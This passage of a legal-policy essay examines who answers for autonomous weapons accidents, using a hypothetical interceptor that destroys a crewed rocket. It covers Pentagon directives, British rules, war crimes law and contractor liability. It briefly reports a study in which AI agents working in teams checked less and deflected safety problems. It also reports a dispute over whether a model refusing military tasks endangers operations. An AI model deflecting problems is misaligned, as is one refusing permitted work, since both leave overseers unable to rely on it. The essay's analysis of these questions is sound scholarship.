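In a memorandum on AI signed on 5 June, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new text appears to have become public by early December, though some of the detail might be in a classified annex that the memorandum also called for. Members of Congress may know more, because section 251 of the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Without a newer public version, the 2023 text remains the best guide to who must do what.

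*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that the updated directive cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the drones and missiles that strike. The current directive applies only to weapons, so it probably does not cover a planning tool like Maven, which played a part in the attack on the school in Minab. CSIS wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, but its wider definition might slow adoption, because more software would have to meet the directive's testing rules and, if no person approved the targets, pass the senior review.

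In April the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. NDTV reports that the new edition describes a future in which the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The document is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check whether the new one makes anyone responsible for an attack that an AI system initiates.

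The rules on software are public and more specific. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense), took effect on 8 September. It holds developers accountable for code written with AI, though the government remains responsible too. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change that is critical to safety or security, and teams must record which AI models and versions they used to write or test the software.

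Those records would help an investigator trace a coding error, but the interceptors' code contained no such error. The instruction also exempts software funded by research and prototype budgets until the software enters acquisition or operational use.

Other new rules pressure officials to approve weapons quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. Under the memorandum, lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need. Each approval step must have a responsible owner and a deadline, and an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

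Giving each step an owner is sensible, but ExecutiveGov mentions a signed explanation only for refusals, so refusing takes more work than approving. If the same rule had applied to the interceptors, a reviewer who refused because of a vague worry about civilian launches would have had to defend that worry in writing.

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, which Hegseth announced on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). An internal memo sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

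The command would have "service-like authorities", so it might both develop weapons and use them, jobs that American law normally separates. A single commander over both would have fewer excuses for not knowing how the table of notified flights worked. But that commander would also be judging weapons that the same headquarters had promised to deliver quickly. Special Operations Command already has a similar double role, and Directive 3000.09 gives its commander the same development duties as the service secretaries.

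### Putting a name to the duty

The American directive divides responsibility among offices according to the stage a weapon has reached, while Britain places more weight on named individuals. The British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers. These officers oversee their organisation's compliance with the ministry's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI systems. After an accident, a British investigator would know whom to question first, but that officer might oversee many systems and know little about how any one of them chooses its targets.

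An experiment with AI agents offers some support for naming one person as responsible. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

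Making checking a particular agent's job probably helped the agents improve, while fear for their careers presumably played no part. Assigning the job could also help in an office that receives flight notices, but people and AI agents differ too much for the study to show that JSP 936 works. The finding applies more directly to the network of AI agents that NDTV reports the Pentagon is building to help commanders.

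The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division in an October 2026 report. Only three of the division's ten authorised posts were filled in February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so reviewers may lack some of the guidance they are supposed to apply.

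The GAO also surveyed officials working on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the interceptors' owners should have found out about the launch pad through this kind of monitoring. Don Bacon, a Republican member of Congress, told a hearing in 2025 that the department often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

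### What a legal review can miss

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

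A legal review can stop a weapon that nobody could use lawfully, such as one that cannot be aimed at a specific target. The interceptors would probably pass, because their normal use is to destroy attacking missiles and the lawyers would see accurate sensors and an exception for notified flights. The lawyers would discover the danger only if they asked how a notice got into the table and what happened when one was missing.

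Reviews also take place at a particular time. If a launch pad opens five years later, the weapon is the same, so its owners may see no reason to consult the lawyers again. Software updates create the opposite problem because they keep changing the weapon. The directive requires new senior approval for a modified weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ "substantially" from those the reviewers approved, but somebody still has to decide which of many small updates makes the difference substantial.

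Military lawyers mostly examine weapons under the laws of war, but the interceptor destroyed a foreign civilian rocket during a period of tension, when there may have been no war. If there was no war, the rules on when a state may use force and the treaties on space would matter more. Article 36 covers these too, because it includes every rule of international law that binds the state. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a review considered these rules and treaties, because the protocol does not require governments to publish their reviews and no international body checks them.

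### Who may hold the off switch

Suppose the contractor had noticed the gap in the interceptors' specification after delivery and wanted to shut them down. The White House memorandum is meant to prevent a company from doing this on its own. Agencies must ensure that no company has the "capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or to modify it materially, without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear from the wording whether a company could keep an off switch with the government's approval, or whether approval matters only for modifications.

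There are good reasons for such a rule. A company's managers are not in the chain of command and may not know that an attack is under way, and an enemy might hack into their switch. In the interceptor case, the contractor knew no more than the commander about the crewed launch, but it might have understood the weakness in the table better than anyone in the armed force. If the contractor had had a guaranteed way to warn an officer who could suspend the system, the armed force could have used that knowledge without giving the company a veto.

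Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is about limits on use, which work differently from an off switch. According to the legal blog Notice & Comment, the company declined to remove restrictions on using its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of American citizens. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordering federal agencies to stop using its products, and banning defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The White House memorandum later directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*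 describes as largely a response to this dispute.

Two courts have reached different results because the Pentagon used two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, holding that one of the laws, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, did not apply. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

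On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The law at issue covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, and the majority held that the supplier need not have hostile intentions. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

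The Pentagon's main concern was that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports two examples that the government gave the court. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that the model would not answer, and the company had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, argues that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

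Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and might supply updates, but the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent.

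Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September decision was still the latest ruling in late November.

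Both sides have a point about responsibility. A commander who must answer for a mission needs to know what a tool will do, and a tool that refuses a command during an attack could be as deadly as one that fires wrongly. But a company that knows its model is unreliable for some purpose acts responsibly when it says so and declines to sell it for that purpose. The Pentagon can then find another supplier, as it would if a missile maker refused to certify a missile for use in the cold. The majority's reasoning that training gives a company lasting influence over a model could also make it harder for the company to claim, after an accident, that the user was responsible for everything the model did.

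### What governments have agreed

Governments have agreed that people must answer for autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed on which people. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the United Nations discusses these weapons, adopted 11 guiding principles. One is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The principles also call for a responsible chain of human command.

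A government that follows these principles cannot excuse an attack by blaming the software. But the principles are not binding, and they do not help an investigator decide whether the commander who activated the interceptors or the official who approved them is responsible.

In September 2026 the expert group put forward elements for a possible international instrument. The review conference in November gave the group two more years but no mandate to negotiate a treaty, so national rules will remain the main controls on these weapons until at least late 2028. Like the American formula, the group's preferred wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", leaves the right amount of judgment to be decided for each weapon.

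### Judging commanders as commanders

One way to make such phrases more definite is to apply the standards of command instead of control. A control standard concerns whether somebody could direct or stop the weapon. Under a command standard, an inquiry would examine whether a commander gave a clear purpose and sensible limits, chose a subordinate fit for the task, and kept track of its progress. *Meaningful Human Command*, a proposal based on Australian doctrine, takes this approach.

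The approach suits weapons that are too fast to supervise. Officers have never controlled every shot their soldiers fire, and armies are used to judging them by their orders and preparations. It also gives a fairly clear result in the interceptor case. The constellation could not understand the purpose of a flight notice or recognise that a rocket had a crew. An officer who put a human subordinate with those limitations in sole charge of the region's sky would have to answer for it, and so would whoever supplied that subordinate.

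The comparison is weaker because a human subordinate carries part of the responsibility. A lieutenant can refuse a criminal order and can be tried for obeying one. Software cannot take on the subordinate's share, so a commander who gave clear orders might be cleared while nobody else answered for that share. A command standard would therefore work best alongside the directive's duties for designers, testers and reviewers. It would add most where AI agents interpret their orders, because the clarity of an order then affects what the agent does.

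### Telling the legislature

All the officials who review a weapon under Directive 3000.09 work for the Secretary of Defense, who may want it in service quickly. Congress has begun to require that some of their decisions be disclosed to outsiders. Section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Another provision, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, concerns notice of waivers. According to NOTUS, a Senate bill pending in June 2026 would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons.

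Notifying Congress cannot by itself stop a weapon. The committees may lack the time or expertise to question a report, and secrecy may prevent them from discussing it in public. But an official who knows that Congress will hear about a waiver has a reason to make sure the need is urgent. Reports of accidents would also let legislators compare cases, which they can now do only when accidents reach the newspapers.

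Such a law would need careful drafting. The House's proposed deadline for the Minab report, for example, would start only after the Pentagon finished its investigation. A deadline that ran from the date of the attack would be harder to avoid. The definition of an incident matters just as much. A duty to report every "unintended engagement", as Directive 3000.09 defines it, would cover the destruction of the crewed rocket, but a duty to report malfunctions would not, because the interceptors met their specification.

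## Criminal liability of programmers, commanders and operators

To convict somebody of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove both a prohibited act, such as directing an attack at civilians, and a guilty mind. The interceptors' logs would supply most of the evidence for the act. But nobody who worked on the constellation wanted to kill astronauts, and nobody seems to have realised that day that it was about to kill them.

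To prove a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to connect the deaths with an armed conflict, but the interceptor fired during a period of tension, when a conflict may not have begun. If there was no armed conflict, ordinary criminal law applies, and in many countries it punishes a careless killing as manslaughter or negligent homicide. War crimes law mostly does not punish carelessness, so the commander's lawyers might prefer to argue that an armed conflict had begun. Suppose that fighting had broken out the day before, and that it did amount to an armed conflict.

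### Intent, knowledge and risk

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless another rule sets a different standard. Under the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, a person intends a death if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses "wilfully" instead. The table applies both standards to the commander who activated the constellation.

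| State of mind | In the interceptor case | Enough at the ICC? | Enough under Protocol I? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the crew dead | Yes | Yes |
| Near-certainty | Knows that a crewed rocket is about to launch and is missing from the table of notified flights | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows that notices sometimes go missing, sees the danger and activates the system anyway | No, on the court's present reading | Yes, on the usual reading |
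| Negligence | Never thinks about missing notices, but should have | No | No |

The dispute is over whether recklessness is enough for guilt under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC). Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023) traces how the court's position changed. In 2007, a panel of judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga accepted that a suspect has a guilty mind if he foresees a crime as a possible result and reconciles himself to it. Lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, which is close to recklessness. Two years later, another panel, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, rejected that reading and required "virtual certainty" that the crime would result. The judges who heard Lubanga's appeal agreed. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation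 and Accountability* (2025), the court also refused, in the case of Germain Katanga, to base guilt on accepting a risk. Some scholars still think that Article 30 covers certain kinds of conscious risk-taking.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, has written much of the work on how this affects autonomous weapons. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Bo points out that "wilfully" in Protocol I is broader and includes recklessness. A commander who took the risk that the table was incomplete might therefore be guilty in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard, but not at the ICC.

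The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Bo concludes that most cases of people working with autonomous systems would not meet even the wider standard, partly because automation changes the conditions in which people think. Someone who trusts the display may not think of a danger, and so cannot consciously accept it.

Statistics alone would rarely prove near-certainty either. In the invented example used earlier, tripling the number of civilian launches raises the chance of at least one wrong engagement in 20 years from 45% to about 83%. An official who knew that could be reckless about the programme as a whole, but the risk to any particular crew would still look tiny.

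No court has tested these arguments. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) found no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or AI targeting systems. In December 2025 the ICC's prosecutors issued a policy on crimes committed by cyber means, according to the American Society of International Law. The ICC Bar Association had complained that the draft did too little to explain how Article 30 applies to opaque or semi-autonomous AI.

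### The programmer

A programmer may write a weapon's code long before a war and far from it, but the Rome Statute requires a war crime to take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Bo argues that this distance need not rule out a prosecution, because programmers may update a weapon during a war, and their control may in a sense continue while the weapon acts on their earlier decisions.

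Causation is also difficult to assign, because the crew would have lived if the programmer had never written the code or if the company had postponed the launch. Bo therefore favours theories of causation that consider which risks a programmer could foresee and which ones it was the programmer's job to prevent. The interceptors' programmer correctly coded a table lookup that somebody else had specified. On this approach, whoever decided that the system should treat a rocket as a target when its notice was missing has a closer causal link to the harm than the programmer.

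The programmer knew that the constellation would attack an unlisted rocket, but not that a crewed rocket would one day be unlisted. Rebecca Crootof's *War Torts* argues that programmers and designers are directly responsible only to the extent that they wilfully contributed to a crime. That would cover a programmer who secretly programmed the interceptors to ignore one company's flight notices, but not one who followed a bad specification.

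A prosecutor could instead accuse the programmer of aiding and abetting. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who helps with a crime, including by providing the means, but only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. This programmer's purpose was to stop missiles. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only that the person knew their help would assist a crime. Under either standard, somebody else must commit or attempt the crime, and it is not clear that anybody did.

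Peacetime cases suggest that prosecutors look first at the person nearest the machine. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, American safety investigators found failings by both the company and its safety driver. Bo notes that prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of Uber ended without charges.

### The programme manager

If the programme manager who accepted the specification is a civilian, the obvious provision is Article 28(b), which makes civilian superiors criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under their effective authority and control. The superior must have known about the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them (quoted in Spadaro, 2023, *A Weapon is No Subordinate*).

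Article 28(b) is a poor fit for a defective specification. Suppose the manager had read a report about the gap in the table and ignored it. The manager would have consciously disregarded information about a product, but not about a crime that staff were about to commit. The contractor's programmers may not even have been the manager's subordinates. Spadaro also argues that the superior of a programmer or developer can be guilty only if a court can attribute a war crime to the programmer or developer. When the programmer is innocent, Article 28(b) therefore protects the manager too, even though the manager had more power to correct the specification.

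### The commander who activated the constellation

The commander is the most natural defendant because the commander chose the region and ordered the activation. Article 25 covers both people who commit a crime themselves and people who order one. Bo cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta's doubt about whether an attack that results from an AI system's failure is legally the user's act. That doubt is weaker in the interceptor case because the constellation attacked exactly the kind of target the commander had told it to attack.

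The commander's state of mind is the main obstacle to conviction. A commander who believed that every unlisted rocket was a missile did not intend to attack civilians. The prosecutor might call the attack indiscriminate, meaning that it struck without distinguishing military targets from civilian ones. Bo points out that neither Protocol I nor the Rome Statute lists a breach of the duty to distinguish as a separate war crime. International judges have instead treated indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, but the prosecutor would then have to prove intent again. The charge is also hard to fit to the facts, because the interceptor hit the object it was aimed at. The better argument would be that a weapon which treats a rocket's absence from a list as proof of hostility cannot distinguish a missile from a passenger flight.

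The duty of precaution in Article 57 of Protocol I fits the commander's failing much better. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is not civilian, and must choose methods that avoid or reduce harm to civilians. Anyone able to stop an attack must do so if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Spadaro thinks the duty of constant care requires commanders to understand how their weapons work. A commander who had hours to telephone the office that receives flight notices, but did not, probably broke this duty.

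Breaking this rule is not an international crime, however. Spadaro explains that a breach can make the state responsible, but that the officer cannot be punished for it under either the Protocol or the ICC's treaty. At most, the commander's failure to call would be evidence in a trial for another crime. If the commander had avoided calling for fear of hearing about a civilian launch, a judge could infer recklessness.

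### The operator who did not abort

War crimes treaties mostly describe actions, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack, but the operator did not launch anything. Most national legal systems also punish a failure to act when the person had a duty to prevent the harm. Protocol I requires states to repress serious violations that result from such failures. The Rome Statute is less clear. Its drafters removed a general provision on omissions, and Bo reports that scholars still disagree about what the removal implies.

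If a court accepts that an omission is enough for criminal liability, the operator must still have had a duty to suspend the attack and been able to fulfil it. Bo thinks the precaution rules can supply that duty. The timing of each step is evidence of whether the operator could have suspended the attack in time. An operator who needs 48 seconds to complete an abort but has only 30 cannot be guilty of failing to complete it. If the system had a command to divert the interceptor in flight, the same operator might have had a minute or more.

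Having time to intervene matters only if the operator has a reason to do so, and the display gave none because it repeated the weapon's error. On these facts, the operator has a stronger defence than anyone else in the chain of command.

Superior orders would not excuse an operator who knew that the system was about to hit civilians. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a subordinate can rely on an order to excuse a war crime only if they were legally obliged to obey it, did not know that it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to watch the screen and trust the system would meet the last condition, but an order to let an interceptor hit a rocket that both the commander and the operator know is carrying a civilian crew plainly would not.

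### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 28(a) of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who knew, or "should have known", that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and who did not take reasonable steps to stop or punish the crimes. The "should have known" standard appeals to people who want to prosecute careless commanders, and some lawyers want to treat the weapon as the subordinate.

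Spadaro gives several reasons why command responsibility doesn't extend to autonomous weapons as if they were subordinates. In the Bemba case, the ICC listed signs that a commander has effective control, such as the power to discipline, promote or replace members of the force. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, think a commander's control over an autonomous weapon is similar enough, because the commander can withdraw it or limit where and when it operates. Spadaro answers that commanders make such decisions about every weapon in an arsenal, which doesn't make those weapons subordinates. A commander must also punish offenders or report them to the authorities, but a weapon can't be put on trial, and reprogramming it is a repair rather than a punishment.

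The most serious objection to applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons is that it depends on a crime by the subordinate, and a crime requires a guilty mind. Weigend (2023), in *Convicting Autonomous Weapons?*, concludes that autonomous weapons lack the conscious moral agency that criminal liability requires. Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid this objection by comparing the weapon to a soldier with an excuse, such as mental illness. The soldier escapes punishment, but a commander who let the soldier kill civilians may still be guilty. They infer that the subordinate's prohibited act is enough for command responsibility. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for a particular person in particular circumstances, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind.

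On Buchan and Tsagourias' view, the interceptors' commander could be criminally liable, because an interceptor killed civilians and a careful commander should perhaps have known that an unlisted rocket might have a crew. On Spadaro's view, the prosecution fails regardless of what the commander should have known, because there was no underlying crime. Spadaro has the better reading of the existing law.

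Governments could change the law by amending the Rome Statute or agreeing a new treaty. Spadaro opposes this because it could make whoever appears to be in control liable for mere negligence, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. Article 28(a) weakens this objection because it already makes some commanders liable for crimes they should have known about. But in those cases a human subordinate committed the crime, whereas under the changed law a commander of interceptors could be convicted of a war crime for an event that nobody intended.

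Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) disputes that new law is necessary, arguing that a commander who deploys a weapon with foreseeable and serious defects can already be liable under command responsibility. It concedes, however, that the doctrine presupposes control over human subordinates and fails when applied to autonomous weapons. The article also does not identify who would have committed the underlying crime. Its argument is therefore more convincing as a proposal than as a description of current law.

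Even if the weapon did count as a subordinate, proving a superior's knowledge could be hard. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges applied a stricter test than the ICC's. The judges required information that actually put the superior on notice of crimes, not just knowledge of some risk. A weapon acting at machine speed may produce no such information before it causes harm.

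### A predictable machine and an honest mistake

Much legal writing about autonomous weapons assumes that the weapon will do something its user did not expect. Greipl imagines a soldier who activates a weapon that learns in order to kill a particular wounded enemy, which is a war crime, but the weapon kills a different wounded soldier. The user meant to kill, but it may be harder to prove that they had the required knowledge of the result, because nobody can predict in detail what such a weapon will do.

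That defence fails when the system did what it was designed to do. The specification sets out how the interceptors respond to an unlisted rocket, and the logs show that they followed it. If a clerk had left out the flight notice to kill the crew, the constellation's reliability would help to convict the clerk, because the clerk could hardly claim to have expected a different result.

People who meant no harm are much harder to convict. A commander could understand the weapon perfectly and still not know about a launch, and an honest mistake about the facts usually defeats a charge of intentionally attacking civilians. Most war crimes law therefore leaves an honest mistake in a specification unpunished, even if it was foolish and many people had years to find it.

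Bo and the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller have debated whether this problem is new. In a 2023 article, Heller compared accidents with autonomous weapons to a soldier attacking a vehicle that he genuinely but wrongly believes is an enemy tank. That soldier commits no crime, so Heller thinks the gap in criminal liability for autonomous weapons is worrying only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers. Bo replied that the existing gap is no reason to accept another. People often use the word "mistake" to hide failures throughout the targeting process, and AI adds stages at which participants can blame somebody else.

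Heller is right that the law already excuses honest mistakes, and it would be strange to excuse the soldier and convict the programmer. But the soldier misjudged one vehicle and had only seconds to decide, while the interceptors will repeat their error with every unlisted rocket until somebody corrects the specification. Those differences could justify a new offence of gross carelessness in preparing a weapon, but they do not show that anyone in the interceptor case intended to attack civilians. Bo expects war crimes law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who take foreseeable risks.

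### One written warning

If an engineer had warned of the danger in writing and somebody had ignored the warning, liability would depend on who received it and how closely it described the launch that went wrong.

| Recipient and time | Content of the warning | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager, two years before | A missing notice would turn a civilian rocket into a target | Perhaps reckless, but conviction unlikely without a subordinate's crime or a close link to the attack |
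| Commander, the day before | Some notices are missing from the table | Reckless; possibly guilty under Protocol I's standard, probably not at the ICC |
| Commander, an hour before | This crewed rocket is missing from the table | Nearly certain of the result; strong case for a war crime, even at the ICC |
| Operator, two minutes before | The rocket on the pad has a crew | Possibly guilty, if the operator could have aborted and the court accepts omissions |

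A warning about this particular launch changes the commander's legal position most. The commander then knows what will happen in the ordinary course of events, not just that the weapon is dangerous in general, and cannot hope that it will behave differently. The warning could also bring back command responsibility. If the commander's own superior received a copy and did nothing, the superior would have a human subordinate, the commander, who was committing a crime.

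Spadaro argues that a first unlawful attack puts both the operator and the superior on notice, and that the superior may then have to suspend use of the system until it is fixed. A commander who reactivated the interceptors a week later with the same table would have a much weaker defence if a second crew died.

A written warning memo is good protection for the engineer because it is evidence of an attempt to prevent the harm. It is also the document most likely to lead to the conviction of the people who read it, so a badly run organisation has a reason to discourage such memos.

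### Dereliction of duty

National military law can punish carelessness that does not amount to a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members are guilty of dereliction of duty if they neglect a duty they knew about or reasonably should have known about. The prosecutor does not have to prove they meant to harm anyone.

A military clerk who forgot to enter the flight notice could be guilty on those terms, but only if entering it was the clerk's job. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to find an officer whose duty was to assign the task. The commander's duty under Directive 3000.09 to use the weapon with appropriate care might also support a charge, although the defence would have ample room to dispute what "appropriate" means.

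The US Air Force has accused officers of this offence after friendly-fire deaths. In 1994 two of its fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. A captain who had led a team of controllers aboard a radar aircraft faced a court-martial for dereliction of duty and was acquitted. In 2004, in a disciplinary proceeding rather than a criminal trial, the Air Force found Major Harry Schmidt guilty of dereliction for dropping a bomb that killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan two years earlier. Schmidt received a reprimand and lost about $5,700 in pay.

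The military code applies mainly to service members, so it would rarely cover a civilian programme manager or the contractor's programmers, who wrote and approved the rule that the clerk's omission triggered.

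## Liability of the contractor, the armed force and the state

The crew's families can claim compensation even if no one is convicted of a crime. They could sue the company that built the interceptors or the armed force that used them, and their government could bring a claim against the other state. If the interceptors were American, the company's best defence would be that the interceptors worked exactly as the government had specified.

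### A defence for equipment that meets its specification

That defence comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, because water pressure can hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outwards. The Court held that a military supplier does not have to pay for a design defect if it can show that:

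1. the government approved a reasonably precise specification;
2. the product matched that specification; and
3. the company told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for negligence, but not over decisions left to officials' discretion, such as the choice of a helicopter design. The Supreme Court reasoned that holding the builder liable for that design would defeat the purpose of this exception, partly because contractors would pass the cost back to the government through higher prices.

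An interceptor that killed a crew by following its specification would meet the second condition, but one that malfunctioned would not, so its maker could be liable. The third condition depends on what the contractor knew. If its engineers realised that a missing flight notice would make a civilian rocket a target, and nobody told the government, the company would lose the defence. If they never thought of this danger, they had nothing to report. The condition therefore discourages companies from hiding dangers but gives them little reason to look for new ones.

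The hardest argument would be about the first condition. The U.S. Supreme Court explained its limits in April 2026 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, a soldier wounded in the attack, sued Fluor for failing to supervise the man. The Court let the suit continue by six votes to three because Fluor had allegedly disobeyed the Army's instructions. *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed it to do "the very thing challenged in the suit". The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which a contract specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not its construction, so state law can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature.

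The families would compare the interceptors to the air conditioner, because the specification did not say what to do if the table of notified flights was out of date, which left the contractor free to add a safeguard. The contractor would compare them to the hatch, because the specification required an attack on any rocket on an attack-like path unless it matched a notified flight. The contractor has the better argument on that wording. It could also cite a case about a helicopter that crashed after its engine took in water and ice and flamed out. Investigators suggested that an automatic restart might have prevented the crash, but Willamette Law Online's *Getz v. The Boeing Company* (2011) reports that the appeals court upheld the defence, so a missing safety feature can be part of a design the government approved.

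### When no specification describes the behaviour

The interceptors follow fixed rules, which an official can read and approve. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) points out that engineers can in principle specify everything that older systems such as Aegis and Patriot will do, but cannot reliably predict what a trained model will do in conditions unlike its training. Suppose the Pentagon replaced the interceptors' rules with a trained model, and the contract required only that it mistake no more than 1 in 10,000 civilian rockets for an attack. That requirement, much like a cooling capacity, would set a level of performance without specifying how the system must achieve it.

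Courts have considered how precise the government's specifications were when deciding whether the government contractor defence applies. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Immune for Osprey Aircraft Crash That Killed Marine* reports that the makers of the Osprey aircraft kept the defence because the government had approved a detailed specification rather than just performance standards. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied the defence to an engineering company sued by Hurricane Katrina flood victims because the specifications for its work were not reasonably precise.

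A model's supplier could reply that the government had approved the training data, the network's design and the tests. That might defeat a claim about the choice of training data, but it is less convincing against a claim about a particular mistake, since no official chose that behaviour. The second condition also gives an odd result, because a fatal error can conform to a contract that allows one error in 10,000. The supplier would still have to disclose the dangers it knew about, and a general statement that AI makes mistakes should not count as a warning about crewed rockets.

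Suppliers of general-purpose models may have even less protection, because *Boyle* generally doesn't cover stock products, which the maker designed without the government's instructions. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) quotes a clause from OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon that permits use "for all lawful purposes" and requires testing before any use in autonomous weapons. The clause limits how the Pentagon may use the model but does not specify how the model will behave. *The Dual-Use AI Boom* predicts a good deal of litigation over how *Boyle* applies to AI.

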